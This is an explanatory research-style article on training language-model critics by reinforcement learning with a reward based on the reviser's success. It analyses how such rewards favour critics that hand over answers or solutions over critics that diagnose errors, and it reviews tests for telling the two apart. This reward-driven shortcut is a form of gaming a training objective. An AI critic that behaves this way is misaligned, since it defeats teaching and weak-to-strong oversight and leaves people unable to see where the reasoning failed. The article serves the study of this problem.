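# Critics that hand over solutions instead of diagnosing errors

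## How a critic is rewarded for another model's success

A critic is a language model that reads a problem and another model's attempt at it, then writes feedback on the attempt, called a critique. The model that made the attempt is the solver, and the model that tries again after reading the critique is the reviser. In most systems, the same model is both solver and reviser. Developers build critics partly to get better answers from models they already have, and partly to help people supervise models whose work is hard to check.

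A critique can help the reviser through a diagnosis, which explains where the attempt goes wrong and why but leaves the repair to the reviser. It can also help through a handover, which does the reviser's work for it, for example by giving the answer. Many developers now train critics by reinforcement learning, which scores a model's outputs and makes high-scoring ones more likely in future. They use a solver-success reward, which the critic earns when the reviser's second attempt is correct. A handover can earn this reward just as a diagnosis can.

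### One training step

Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, built a system of this kind, called CTRL, for competitive programming problems. Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model specialised for code, acts as both solver and reviser, and its weights stay frozen during training. The critic starts as a copy of the same model, and only its weights are updated.

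1. The solver reads a programming problem x and writes a program y′.
2. The critic reads x and y′ and writes a critique c, under a prompt that forbids direct solutions.
3. The reviser receives the problem, its own first program and the critique, and writes a new program y.
4. A checker marks y. In CTRL the checker is a sandbox that runs the program on the problem's unit tests, which compare its output with the output it ought to give. The mark R(y) is 1 if the program passes every test and 0 otherwise.
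5. The mark becomes the critic's reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the critic's weights accordingly.

The quantity that training tries to raise is

J(θ) = E[R(y)],

where θ stands for the critic's weights and E for an average. The average runs over problems, over first attempts, over the critiques the critic might write and over the revisions the reviser might write in response. In words, the objective is the reviser's pass rate on its second attempt. The critique enters through the probability of each revision:

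π_θ(y | x, y′) = Σ_c Q_θ(c | x, y′) · π(y | x, y′, c).

Here Q_θ is the critic and π is the frozen model that acts as the reviser. For each possible critique, the formula multiplies the probability that the critic writes it by the probability that the reviser then writes y, and it adds up these products. Because the objective sums over critiques, two critics whose revisers pass equally often get the same score, regardless of what the critics wrote.

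### From marks to weight updates

Xie and colleagues do not start with this objective, because only a small fraction of the critiques a model might write lead to a successful revision. Before any training, Qwen2.5-Coder's critiques of its own programs raised its pass rate on CodeContests, a set of hard programming problems, from 7.88% to just 8.36%.

The first stage of training is therefore supervised: the critic learns to imitate example critiques. Xie and colleagues ran each first attempt in the sandbox and gave the model a hint based on the result. If the program passed, the hint was to praise it briefly, and if it failed every test, the hint was to start over. If it passed some tests, the hint contained a failing input with the expected and actual output, and if it crashed, the hint contained the error message. The model wrote its critique with the hint in view. Xie and colleagues discarded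 critiques that mentioned the hint and trained the critic on the rest with the hints removed, so that it had to learn to write such critiques from the problem and program alone.

The second stage is reinforcement learning with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which scores each sample against others drawn for the same input. For one problem and one first attempt, CTRL's critic writes a group of eight critiques. The reviser produces one new program for each, and the sandbox marks all eight. Each critique then gets an advantage:

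Aᵢ = (R(yᵢ) − μ) / σ,

where μ is the mean mark in the group and σ is the standard deviation, a measure of how far the marks spread around the mean. The advantage measures how much better or worse a critique did than its siblings, in units of that spread. Suppose that two of the eight revisions pass. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so the two successful critiques get an advantage of about +1.7 and the other six about −0.6. Training makes the first two more likely and the six less likely. If all eight revisions pass, or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the critic learns nothing from that group. Xie and colleagues count this as a benefit, since it concentrates training on attempts where the choice of critique makes a difference.

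One further term limits how far a single update can move the critic, and another, weighted at 0.001, penalises drift from a reference version of the model.

Xie and colleagues first tried an older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which trains a second network to predict the reward and uses its predictions to assign credit. The predictions were unstable. The researchers attributed this to the fact that a critique's accuracy, completeness and constructiveness depend on one another, so the network could not identify which part of the critique had earned the reward. GRPO doesn't use a second network, but it gives the whole critique a single score, so training encourages or discourages a sentence that finds the bug and a sentence that dictates the repair together.

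The training data came from TACO, a collection of 26,443 competition problems with test cases, of which 18,820 remained after filtering. The solver supplied four different first attempts at each problem, giving 32 critiques and 32 graded revisions per problem. After both training stages, one round of critique and revision brought the CodeContests pass rate to 11.76%, compared with 8.36% for a critic trained only in the supervised stage. The share of programs that went from right to wrong under revision fell from 3.03% to 0.85%. These gains help a user who wants working programs, but the reward is based on the pass rate, so the higher rate is no evidence about what the critiques contain.

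### Three versions of the reward

CTRL rewards the critic only for the correctness of the revision. *Critique-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares this reward, which is 1 if the revision is right and 0 if it is wrong, with two others that depend on both attempts. Its critics worked mainly on mathematics questions, again with a frozen model as solver and reviser. The change in correctness is the score of the revision minus the score of the first attempt, so a critic loses a point when a right answer becomes wrong. The graded reward gives 1.0 for turning a wrong answer into a right one, 0.2 for keeping a right answer right, and 0 whenever the revision is wrong.

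| First attempt → second attempt | Correctness of the revision | Change in correctness | Graded reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| wrong → right | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| right → right | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| wrong → wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| right → wrong | 0 | −1 | 0 |

Xi and colleagues write each reward as a function of the question, the first attempt, the critique and the second attempt. The formulas for all three rewards use only the two marks, so the critique itself never appears in them.

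The choice among the three rewards also makes little difference. In CTRL's version of GRPO, all eight critiques in a group concern the same first attempt. If that attempt was wrong, the three rewards are identical. If it was right, they differ by a constant or by a factor of 0.2. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation removes both differences, so the advantages are the same. Critique-RL uses a related algorithm, RLOO, which subtracts an average but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the factor of 0.2 remains. Even so, when Xi and colleagues swapped the rewards in the final stage of their method, accuracy on the MATH benchmark was 48.6% with correctness of the revision, 48.2% with the change in correctness and 47.7% with the graded reward.

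Xi and colleagues' full method adds a fourth reward that uses something the critic wrote. The reward is 1 when the critic's verdict on the first attempt (correct or incorrect) matches the truth. They also prompt the critic to judge each step, but the formula uses only the verdict on the whole attempt, so a critic can earn this reward without saying where the error is.

### Four critiques of one mistake

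An invented example makes the difference between diagnosis and handover concrete. The problem: a tank holds 240 litres; pump A alone fills it in 6 hours and pump B alone in 3 hours; how long do the two pumps take together? The solver writes:

- Step 1. Pump A delivers 240 / 6 = 40 litres an hour.
- Step 2. Pump B delivers 240 / 3 = 80 litres an hour.
- Step 3. With both pumps on, the rate is the average, 60 litres an hour.
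- Step 4. The tank fills in 240 / 60 = 4 hours.

The correct answer is 2 hours, and the mistake is in step 3. Here are four critiques that a critic might write.

| Kind | Critique | Work left for the reviser |
|---|---|---|
| Answer leak | "The answer is incorrect. The tank fills in 2 hours." | Copy the number |
| Rewrite | "Pump A delivers 40 litres an hour and pump B delivers 80. Together they deliver 120. 240 / 120 = 2, so the tank fills in 2 hours." | Copy the solution |
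| Dictated fix | "Add the two hourly rates, then divide 240 by the sum." | Carry out two sums |
| Diagnosis | "Steps 1 and 2 are right. Step 3 is wrong: averaging the rates treats the pumps as if they took turns, but they run at the same time." | Find the right combined rate and finish the problem |

An answer leak, a rewrite and a dictated fix are all handovers. The answer leak reveals only that there is an error. The rewrite contains the correct third step, so a reader could find the error by comparing it with the attempt line by line, but the critic has not pointed to it. The dictated fix is the hardest to classify because a critic can put one next to a good diagnosis. A critic that wrote "Step 3 is wrong" and then told the reviser to add the rates would locate the error but still do the reviser's thinking.

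Any reviser that can follow instructions will probably answer "2 hours" after each of the first three critiques, and a competent one will also do so after the diagnosis. The checker then marks all four revisions correct, so the four critiques get the same reward under each of the three formulas above. If they are in the same GRPO group, they also get the same advantage.

### Why developers use this reward

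Xie and colleagues use the reviser's success as a proxy for evaluating critiques directly, which they describe as an open challenge. One difficulty is that several critiques may lead to the same correct answer, so there is no single right critique to compare against. Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues (2023) gave this as their reason for judging critiques by the final result in *RL4F*.

Human graders can be unreliable judges of critiques. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), people wrote summaries with a deliberate, hard-to-spot flaw, and a second group tried to find what was wrong. The second group found the planted flaw 27% of the time without help and 45% of the time with model-written critiques. The people who wrote the flawed summaries also accepted only about 73% of the unassisted group's critiques as valid. The task involved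 reading long passages, and graders might do better on a short proof or program. Still, a reward based on such judgements would be quite noisy.

Critiques are also expensive to collect. The training data that Saunders and colleagues released includes tens of thousands of human-written critiques, revisions and ratings. Akyürek and colleagues call human critiques "expensive to obtain" and note that people cannot write them as fast as a model produces outputs. Xi and colleagues raise the same objection to critiques labelled by a stronger model, and add that these often look quite different from anything the model in training would write. Programming problems, however, often come with unit tests, and mathematics problems with answers. Checking a second attempt against these is cheap, and developers can do it millions of times.

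This kind of reward predates CTRL. Saunders and colleagues had trained their critics on human demonstrations and used revisions only to check that the critiques were useful. In 2023, Akyürek and colleagues trained a small critic with a reward based on how closely a frozen GPT-3's revised text matched a reference text, so the score was graded rather than pass or fail. *Retroformer* (Yao, Heinecke and colleagues, 2023) trained a model to write reflections on an agent's failed attempts and rewarded it with the difference in score between one attempt and the next, an early form of the change-in-correctness reward.

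### Hinters and tutors

Much of the direct evidence about handovers comes from two neighbouring kinds of model, which earn their reward in the same way.

A hinter writes hints that help a solver succeed on a hard problem. Hints are usually meant to help the solver train under GRPO, since, as described above, it learns nothing from a group of attempts that all get the same mark. If the solver gets a problem right with probability p, a group of G attempts contains both successes and failures with probability 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G. With eight attempts, that is about 8% for a solver that succeeds 1% of the time and over 99% for one that succeeds half the time. *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trains a hinter to make such mixed groups more likely on hard problems. When every attempt at a problem has failed, the hinter reads the problem, one failed attempt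 and a known correct solution, then writes several candidate hints. The solver tries again under each. The hinter's reward is based on the solver's success, with two corrections. It rises with the success rate up to one half and then falls, reaching zero if every attempt succeeds, and it shrinks when success depends heavily on the hint.

A tutor talks with a simulated student, usually a smaller or weaker model, over several turns. In *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025) let the student answer several times after the conversation, with the conversation still in view, and rewarded the tutor with the share of correct answers. They trained the tutor with GRPO on eight conversations per problem. Judge models subtract a penalty of weight λ when the tutor teaches badly, for instance by giving the solution away. With λ set to zero, the reward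 is just the share of correct answers. *The Assistance Dilemma* (2026) rewards the tutor with the student's improvement as a share of the possible improvement, so raising a student from 40% to 70% counts as one half, provided the tutor has not handed over the solution.

Hinters and tutors are good evidence about what the reward favours, but weaker evidence about how often a critic will manage to deliver it. Xia and colleagues' hinter sees the reference solution, whereas CTRL's critic sees only the problem and the attempt during reinforcement learning, so it can hand over a correct solution only if it can work one out. The tutor in Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues' set-up shares a conversation of up to sixteen turns with the student, so it has up to about eight turns in which to give things away, while a critic in CTRL's training has one.

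## Why handing over the solution earns the reward

Suppose that the solver's first attempt is wrong. A critic that hands over a solution earns the reward if it can solve the problem itself and the reviser copies the solution correctly. Call the probabilities of these two steps q and c. A critic that writes a diagnosis earns the reward if it locates the error, with probability d, and the reviser then repairs the attempt, with probability f. The expected rewards are

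handover: q × c

diagnosis: d × f

In a hypothetical example, a critic solves 60% of the problems that the solver got wrong, and the reviser copies the solution correctly 95% of the time, so handing over the solution earns an average reward of 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.57. The same critic locates the error 70% of the time, and the reviser then repairs it half the time, so a diagnosis earns 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35. The critic is better at finding errors than at solving problems, but it earns more by solving them because copying a solution is much easier for the reviser than repairing an error.

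| Critic (invented numbers) | Handover | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Solves 60% of the problems | 0.57 | 0.35 |
| Sees the reference solution, so q is near 1 | about 0.95 | 0.35, or more if the reference helps it find errors |
| Solves 10% of the problems | under 0.10 | 0.35, or less if it is also worse at finding errors |

With these values of d, f and c, handing over the solution earns more reward than diagnosing the error if the critic solves more than about 37% of the problems. In general, it earns more whenever q/d is greater than f/c.

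These products are a simplification because they count every other case as a failure. A reviser can succeed after a useless critique just because it gets another try, and it can ignore a wrong answer from the critic. Both effects raise the reward a little for either kind of critique.

The value of 0.5 for f is probably too high when the reviser is a small model and the problems are hard. In *In-Place Feedback* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2025), GPT-5-mini wrote feedback on wrong answers. It could see the correct answer but did not reveal it, and it pointed to the earliest critical error and suggested a fix. After one round, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B rose from 55.0% to 68.4% on hard problems from the MATH benchmark and from 10.3% to 17.5% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. It repaired about 30% of its wrong answers in mathematics and 8% in science. The smaller Gemma-3-4B repaired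 about 22% and 4%. A pure diagnosis would probably have done worse, since this feedback also suggested a fix. But GPT-5-mini may have located some of the errors incorrectly, in which case the figures understate f.

Choi and colleagues describe three ways a reviser can fail despite good feedback. It can spoil correct parts of the attempt, ignore the feedback and repeat the mistake, or correct the mistake and then go wrong later. A reviser that copies a final answer avoids the third failure because it does no reasoning after copying.

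### One group of four critiques

The same preference appears within a single GRPO update. In the two-pump problem, the solver averaged the rates in step 3 and answered 4 hours instead of 2. Suppose the critic writes a group of four critiques, and the reviser makes a mistake after the diagnosis.

| Critique | What the reviser does | Mark | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer leak: "The tank fills in 2 hours." | Writes 2 hours | 1 | +1 |
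| Dictated fix: "Add the two hourly rates, then divide 240 by the sum." | Divides 240 by 120 and gets 2 hours | 1 | +1 |
| Diagnosis: "Step 3 is wrong: averaging treats the pumps as if they took turns, but they run at the same time." | Uses the faster pump's rate alone and gets 3 hours | 0 | −1 |
| Vague critique: "Some of this reasoning needs another look." | Repeats 4 hours | 0 | −1 |

The marks have a mean and standard deviation of 0.5, so each success gets an advantage of +1 and each failure gets −1. The diagnosis is entirely correct, but training discourages it as strongly as it does the vague critique.

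Bad luck of this kind averages out over many groups, but the average still favours the handovers. Suppose the reviser repairs the attempt after half of such diagnoses, while the other three critiques always get the marks in the table. When the repair works, three of the four marks are 1, and the diagnosis gets about +0.58. When it fails, the diagnosis gets −1. Its average advantage in this group is therefore about −0.21, compared with +0.79 for each of the two handovers.

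The result would be different if the two handovers were replaced by vague critiques that failed. The diagnosis would then get +1.73 when the repair worked and 0 when it didn't, because a group of four failures produces no advantage. Its average would be +0.87, so the critic would learn to diagnose, even though the reviser and the diagnosis were the same. How often a critic produces handovers early in training therefore matters, because once they appear regularly, diagnoses are scored against them.

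### What opens the shortcut

Comparing q/d with f/c suggests that handovers are likely when, for example, the critic is stronger than the solver. Since q is the critic's success rate on problems that the solver has just got wrong, it's high only if the critic can do things that the solver can't. A stronger critic will usually be better at locating errors too, but that raises its reward less. With the invented numbers above, each extra point of q adds 0.95 points of reward, while each extra point of d adds 0.5, because half of the good diagnoses don't lead to a correct answer.

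*A²utoLPBench* (2026), a benchmark of linear programming problems, illustrates how much the relative strength of solver and critic matters, though its critics were not trained on a solver-success reward. MiMo-V2.5 solved 13.2% of the problems alone and DeepSeek-V4 solved 26.4%. When DeepSeek-V4 criticised MiMo-V2.5's work, it rescued eight problems and spoiled none. When DeepSeek-V4 was the solver, criticism from MiMo-V2.5 caused two regressions, and DeepSeek-V4 did best as its own critic. At least one rescue came from a diagnosis rather than a handover. The critic pointed out that a total surplus of 674 exceeded a total deficit of 398, so the solver's strict equalities could not hold, and the solver replaced them with inequalities. A stronger critic can offer both better diagnoses and better solutions, and the reward determines which it gives.

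A critic that holds the reference solution is the extreme case, because it can hand over a correct solution without solving anything. With f at 0.5, a diagnosis would earn only 0.5 even if the reference let the critic locate every error, while copying would earn 0.95. Developers still have a reason to show critics the reference. *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) gives an example in which a critic with no reference approved a wrong solution, while a critic that had first analysed a reference solution located the error. This suggests that a reference can raise d as well as q, although one example can't show by how much. *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search* (2026) evidently anticipated copying, since its critique prompt puts the student's attempt before the reference to stop the critic from quoting the reference.

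Showing the critic only the final answer may be worse than showing it a full solution, because the answer is trivial to leak and gives much less help with finding the error. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examined 24 pieces of model reasoning that contained an error but ended in the correct answer. It concluded that the reference answer doesn't help a monitor in such cases, because the final answer doesn't reveal the error. A critic usually earns its reward on attempts whose answer is wrong. There the reference answer does reveal that an error exists, but it doesn't show which step contains it.

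### Reviewers whose correct warnings go unused

The remaining case is a reviser that makes poor use of feedback. In *Precise but Uncoupled*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how often a correct warning leads to a correct answer. They trained no critics, so the study is evidence about revisers but not about what a critic learns from them. They ran 4,181 olympiad-level mathematics problems through two arrangements, using gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, in every role.

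One arrangement is a pipeline. A planner breaks the problem down, an executor writes a candidate answer, and a reviewer either approves it or sends it back with a critique. The other is a group discussion where three peers work on a shared candidate answer and submit it only when all three approve. Both allow up to three submissions per problem.

| | Pipeline with a reviewer | Group discussion |
|---|---|---|
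| Warnings that concerned a wrong answer | 86.1% | 64.4% |
| Such warnings after which the answer changed | 33.6% | 93.5% |
| Such warnings after which the answer became right | 5.1% | 28.6% |
| Problems solved in the end | 85.2% | 89.2% |

The pipeline's reviewer raised fewer false alarms, but its warnings had much less effect. When the first candidate was wrong, the pipeline kept the same wrong answer 48.8% of the time, compared with 26.2% for the discussion.

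Yang and colleagues then tried two changes to the pipeline. The first required the executor to begin its reply by acknowledging what the reviewer had noted. The share of problems solved fell to 82.5%, and the share of correct warnings that changed the answer fell to 17.5% according to the paper's main text, or 20.0% according to its appendix. The executor could write the acknowledgment without changing the answer. The second change put the critique directly into the executor's working context, next to the candidate answer. The share of problems solved rose to 86.3%, but correct warnings still changed the answer less often than in the original pipeline.

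A smaller replication on 835 problems, with Google's Gemma 3 27B as the working model, found the same gap between precision and effect. Correct warnings changed the answer 9.2% of the time and fixed it 0.9% of the time in the pipeline, compared with 74.2% and 17.4% in the discussion. But this time the pipeline solved more problems (65.6% against 58.7%), so a reviser that acts on more critiques doesn't always get better results. False alarms may be one reason. In the main experiment, when a reviewer wrongly flagged a correct answer, the pipeline kept that answer 92% of the time, compared with 71% for the discussion.

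It is tempting to conclude that poor uptake must push a critic towards handovers, but this depends on why the uptake is poor. A reviser that ignores every kind of critique equally often lowers c and f by the same factor. The ratio f/c stays the same, and so does the critic's preference. One of the pipeline's failures shows that a reviser can also ignore a handover. The reviewer told the executor to change its final answer and supplied a new one, but the pipeline submitted the old answer unchanged. (The reviewer's answer differed from the official one too.)

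When an answer changed, the new answer was right only about 15% of the time in the pipeline and about 31% in the discussion. A correct handover leaves the reviser nothing to work out. If the pipeline's executor accepted handovers as often as it accepted other critiques, 33.6% of the time, and then copied them correctly 95% of the time, c would be about 0.32, compared with 0.051 for f. A handover would then earn more reward once the critic could solve 16 problems for every 100 in which it could locate the error. In the discussion, the threshold is about 32.

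This calculation assumes that the executor would accept correct handovers at the ordinary rate, which nobody has measured. Yang and colleagues also count a warning as correct if the answer it rejects is wrong, without checking whether the reviewer located the error. The reviewer is therefore responsible for some of the failures, and the true f may be higher than 0.051.

### Critics no stronger than their solvers

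A critic that starts as a copy of its solver, as CTRL's does, has fewer correct solutions to hand over. It fails on many of the problems that its solver fails on, so its q on those problems is lower than its overall success rate. Qwen2.5-Coder's unaided pass rate on CodeContests is 7.88%, so such a critic would at first earn well under 0.08 by solving the problems its solver had missed.

A weak critic may also diagnose errors poorly. Before training any critics, Xie and colleagues paired solvers and critics of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and let the critics see the results of running the code. With the smallest critic, the pass rate fell by a third for the smallest solver and by 9% for the middle one, and stayed level for the largest. The largest critic raised the pass rate of a solver its own size by half. Pass rates on this benchmark are low, so a few problems can produce large relative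 changes, and results for the other pairings are uneven.

A critic that is only as capable as its solver can still succeed by trying the problem again. Language models give different answers on different tries, so a solver that gets a problem right 30% of the time will often fail once and succeed on the next try. The critic can ignore the attempt, solve the problem itself and present its plan as advice. If its answer differs from the solver's, it can add that the attempt contains a mistake without finding it. When the plan is right and the reviser follows it, the checker marks the result correct and the critic earns the reward for what was a second attempt at the problem.

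Critiques in CTRL have a section for improvement suggestions, where a critic can hand over a solution. In one published example, the problem asks whether a circular array can satisfy a list of conditions on which neighbours are equal. The critique first says, in general terms, that the program mishandles the point where the circle closes. It then lays out the steps of a different algorithm, which groups the positions that must be equal, tracks the groups with a union-find data structure, and checks for conflicts at the end. A reviser could write a correct program from these steps without knowing why the first one failed.

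CTRL's pass rates are compatible with a critic that always retries the problem and hands over its solution, though they don't show that the trained critic did this. About 92% of the solver's first programs were wrong, and revision with the trained critic repaired 4.73% of all programs, or about 5% of the wrong ones. A fresh attempt by the same solver would repair 7.88% of the wrong ones if all the problems were equally hard, and fewer in practice, since failures cluster on hard problems. Second tries could therefore match the trained critic's repair rate, provided the critic could also tell which programs to leave alone.

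Training may also make the critic better at solving the problems itself. In CTRL only the critic learns, and the reward favours critiques that contain ideas that work. A critic that started level with its solver may therefore overtake it, which would raise q and increase the reward for handovers as training goes on. Xie and colleagues didn't test the trained critic as a solver.

### Is a handover a fault?

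If a user only wants a correct program or the right tax bill, a correct handover gives them what they asked for. It's also reliable because it doesn't depend on the reviser's ability to repair its own work. Some developers accept handovers and let the model write whatever helps. In *How to Train Your Advisor*, Asawa, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained small open-weight models to write advice for models that users can reach only through an API. They based the reward on the advised model's final output and didn't restrict the format of the advice.

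On a benchmark where the task is to calculate the tax a person owes, GPT-4.1 mini was right 64.8% of the time alone, 52.0% with an untrained advisor and 76.8% with a trained one. The advisor saw a first attempt before it wrote its advice, so it worked much like a critic. The trained advisor also raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 67.2% to 85.6% without further training. The test set had only 25 problems, so the exact sizes of these gains are uncertain. Even so, anyone who wants tax calculations would prefer the trained advisor, whether it explains the mistakes or does the calculation itself.

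Whether handing over the solution is a problem depends on what else the feedback is for, such as teaching the solver to do better later without help. In work on hinters, Xia and colleagues contrast two hints for a solver that has failed to simplify an expression. One suggests factoring the left-hand side, which the solver might have thought of on its own. The other states that x² − 5x + 6 = (x − 2)(x − 3), which does the critical step for it.

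They capture the difference with hint reliance. For one attempt, this is the log-probability that the solver gives the attempt with the hint in view, minus the log-probability without it. Averaged over the correct attempts, it gives a figure ρ. If s_h is the solver's success rate with the hint and s its rate without, then

s ≥ s_h · exp(−ρ).

If a hint produces 90% success with ρ = 0.5, the solver must succeed at least 55% of the time without it. With ρ = 6, that minimum falls to 0.2%, so a high ρ leaves open whether the solver could succeed without the hint.

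Xia and colleagues also show that ρ is the sum of two parts. One is log(s_h / s), which measures how much the hint raises the success rate. The other measures how different the correct attempts look with and without the hint. An answer leak is likely to do badly on the second part, because a solver that has the answer can write it down with little working, which it rarely does without the hint. Training on these attempts reinforces copying, which is useless once the hint is gone. This concern doesn't apply to a reviser with frozen weights, as in CTRL, because it learns nothing from the critiques.

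Another purpose of a critique is to show a person, or another model, where the error lies. A handover doesn't do this, even when its answer is right. A reader who sees two different answers with no explanation may be no better able to tell which to believe. The reader also can't tell when a correct answer rests on bad reasoning. In one case from *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, a model answering a question about violin physics correctly said that a resonance frequency goes down, but its argument was about the amplitude, which is a different quantity. A solver-success reward gives a critic no reason to point this out, since the answer is already correct.

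The third purpose is to help a solver that is stronger than the critic, as would happen if people used weaker models to supervise more capable ones. A weaker critic can rarely solve a problem that the solver could not, so q is low, and a reviser that trusts a wrong solution from the critic may give up a correct answer. Finding an error can be easier than solving the problem, so diagnosis is more promising. Xie and colleagues report that their critic raised GPT-4o's score on CodeContests from 20.61% to 23.03%, although the critic's base model is much weaker on that benchmark, and they present this as evidence for this kind of oversight. Revision fixed 4.97% of all programs and broke 2.55%. On LiveCodeBench, another programming benchmark, GPT-4o did better with the untrained critic (35.36%) than with the trained one (33.39%).

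A weaker model can sometimes pass on knowledge that a stronger one lacks. Asawa and colleagues trained an advisor for translation from Kalamang, a language with very few written sources. It raised GPT-4o mini's score from 33.1 to 45.8 on a scale of similarity to the correct translation, but raised GPT-5's only from 46.2 to 47.8. The researchers explain that GPT-5 had already filled most of the gap on its own. A handover can help a stronger solver while the critic knows something the solver doesn't, but the benefit shrinks as the solver catches up.

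## How to tell a handed-over solution from a diagnosis

Anyone who wants a critic for teaching or supervision needs to know whether it diagnoses errors or hands over solutions, and the reviser's accuracy doesn't show this. The critic in the earlier example repaired 57% of the failed attempts by handing over solutions. A critic that located 95% of the errors would reach the same 57% by diagnosis if the reviser could repair 60% of the attempts whose errors had been located.

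Some of the rise in accuracy may not depend on the critique's reasoning, because a reviser told only that its answer was wrong can rule that answer out before trying again. A gain can therefore come from the verdict alone, from the diagnosis, or from a handed-over solution. Several tests can help distinguish these sources, and they range in effort from a text search to an experiment that needs a label for every failure.

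### Searching the critique for the solution

The simplest test is to check whether the correct answer appears in the critique. In *RefCritic*, Tang, Xiang and colleagues (2025) used a screen of this type when they trained critics for mathematics. They prompted the critic not to expose any answer, and they used rules to remove example critiques that risked leaking the solution before the supervised stage of training. They do not report how many critiques leaked. The reward in their later reinforcement learning stage has no term for leaks, so the screen affected only the examples that the critic imitated in the supervised stage.

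Searching a critique for the final answer can flag a diagnosis by mistake and miss a handed-over solution. In the two-pump problem, where the answer is 2 hours, a search for the number 2 flags the diagnosis because it begins "Steps 1 and 2 are right". The search misses the dictated fix, which tells the reviser to add the hourly rates but doesn't contain that number. Searching for "2 hours" would remove the false alarm but still miss the dictated fix. In programming there is usually no short final answer to search for.

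A developer can also measure how much of the revised solution was already in the critique. A good critique often quotes the faulty line, and a good reviser keeps the correct steps, so the measure should count only passages that appear in both the critique and the revision but not in the first attempt. A rewrite would score high, but a dictated fix might not, because the critic can describe an algorithm in English and the reviser can write it in code with hardly a phrase in common. The union-find critique from CTRL would score low for this reason.

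Using a model to check critiques for leaked solutions can catch paraphrases that a text search misses, but the result depends on the model's rubric. Without this check, high text overlap is good evidence of a rewrite, but low overlap is only weak evidence that the critic is diagnosing errors.

### Comparing the critique with simpler help

A second test is to rerun the same problems with less help and check how much of the gain remains. This requires more model calls but no labels beyond the correct answers. Three baselines are useful.

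- The critic solves the failed problems alone. Its success rate is an estimate of q, and so of the most that handovers could achieve. If the critic solves 10% of these problems and the reviser repairs 30% of them, copied solutions probably explain no more than a third of the repairs.
- The solver tries again without feedback. This measures how often a second try succeeds by luck.
- The reviser receives only the verdict. This measures what it gains from knowing which answers to reconsider.

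In *LEDGE*, Agarwal, Gangrade and colleagues (2026) ran baselines of this type on image generation. In their system, a critic model compares a generated image with the prompt and writes an editing instruction, which a separate image editor carries out as the reviser. The images came from Stable Diffusion 1.5, an older image generator. GenEval, a benchmark with an automatic object detector, checked whether each image had the right objects in the right numbers, colours and positions. Of 2,212 images, 1,324 failed.

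With an untrained critic, Qwen3-VL-8B, the editor repaired 226 images and spoiled 23 correct ones. Agarwal and colleagues also tried a fixed instruction that quoted the prompt and asked the editor to make the image satisfy it. With that instruction, the editor repaired 246 images and spoiled 63. The overall difference was not statistically significant. The critic's descriptions of the errors were thus no more useful for repairing images than a generic request, and any advantage it had came from spoiling fewer correct images.

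They also measured how often a second try succeeds by chance. In a sample of 374 failures, regenerating the image with a new random seed repaired 16%, while editing with correct instructions repaired 37%. On prompts that ask for a certain number of objects, regeneration repaired 15 of 58 failures and correct instructions repaired 13. A critic with a similar repair rate on these prompts could look useful even though regeneration did just as well.

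These baselines are good at detecting a critic that adds nothing. They are less informative about one that clearly beats them all. Such a critic must be passing on more than a verdict, but that could be a diagnosis, a solution or both. Even if the critic can solve most of the failed problems itself, it could still be diagnosing the errors.

### Altering the critique

In the next test, the developer alters the critique and gives it to the same reviser. If masking the final answer removes the gain, the reviser was probably copying that answer. The reviser was probably not using the diagnosis if the gain remains after the developer corrupts it. Each alteration requires a new set of altered critiques and revisions.

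In *MulFeRL*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) altered verdicts and diagnoses but did not mask answers. When all eight of a solver's attempts at a problem fail during training, GPT-4o writes feedback and the solver tries again with it. The feedback has an "issue" part, which identifies the earliest mistake and quotes the line containing it, and a "fix steps" part. The prompt forbids a full solution or the final number. GPT-4o was not trained on a solver-success reward, so the results concern which parts of the feedback a reviser uses, not what a critic learns to write.

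Li and colleagues gave the trained models one round of feedback on eight benchmarks in mathematics, science and general reasoning. They compared full feedback with a bare verdict, written feedback based on a flipped verdict, and written feedback whose diagnostic content was entirely corrupted. The table gives average accuracy in per cent for models trained with MulFeRL and for models trained with ordinary GRPO, which received no feedback in training.

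| Feedback at test time | MulFeRL, Qwen2.5-7B | MulFeRL, Qwen3-4B | GRPO, Qwen2.5-7B | GRPO, Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.26 | 68.36 | 39.58 | 61.24 |
| Verdict only | 47.30 | 69.09 | 41.44 | 62.68 |
| Flipped verdict | 43.78 | 66.19 | 37.73 | 58.70 |
| Corrupted diagnosis | 44.80 | 67.04 | not tested | not tested |
| Full feedback | 51.72 | 72.05 | 43.83 | 64.76 |

Full feedback added 5.5 points for the first MulFeRL model and 3.7 for the second. The verdict alone gave about a fifth of each gain, so most of the benefit came from the written content. Feedback with a flipped verdict or a corrupted diagnosis left the models worse off than no feedback, which means they were acting on it. The verdict alone added about one point, and accuracy varied between runs with a standard deviation of roughly half a point to one point, so the verdict's exact share is uncertain.

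For the GRPO models, the verdict accounted for over 40% of the gain. Different prompts may explain part of this gap, but the gap also suggests that how the gain splits between verdict and content depends on the reviser as well as the feedback. If a reviser is bad at using written feedback, a good diagnosis will seem to help little more than a verdict alone.

The reviser therefore has to stay the same across the comparison. In another experiment, Li and colleagues matched the feedback in training to the feedback at test time. The Qwen2.5-7B model trained only on verdicts scored 43.05% when tested with a verdict, while the model trained on full feedback scored 47.30% with a verdict. The extra 4 points come from better training, but a developer who compared 43.05% with 51.72% would wrongly credit them to the feedback at test time.

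Comparing MulFeRL's variants can't separate the effect of a diagnosis from that of a dictated fix, because the full feedback contains both. A version with only the "issue" part would have been the natural next comparison. The set-up may also favour the fixes, because the reviser is given the problem and the feedback but not its own earlier attempt, and is prompted to solve the problem again from scratch. It can use a plan, but a remark about an error in step 3 is much less useful if it can't see step 3.

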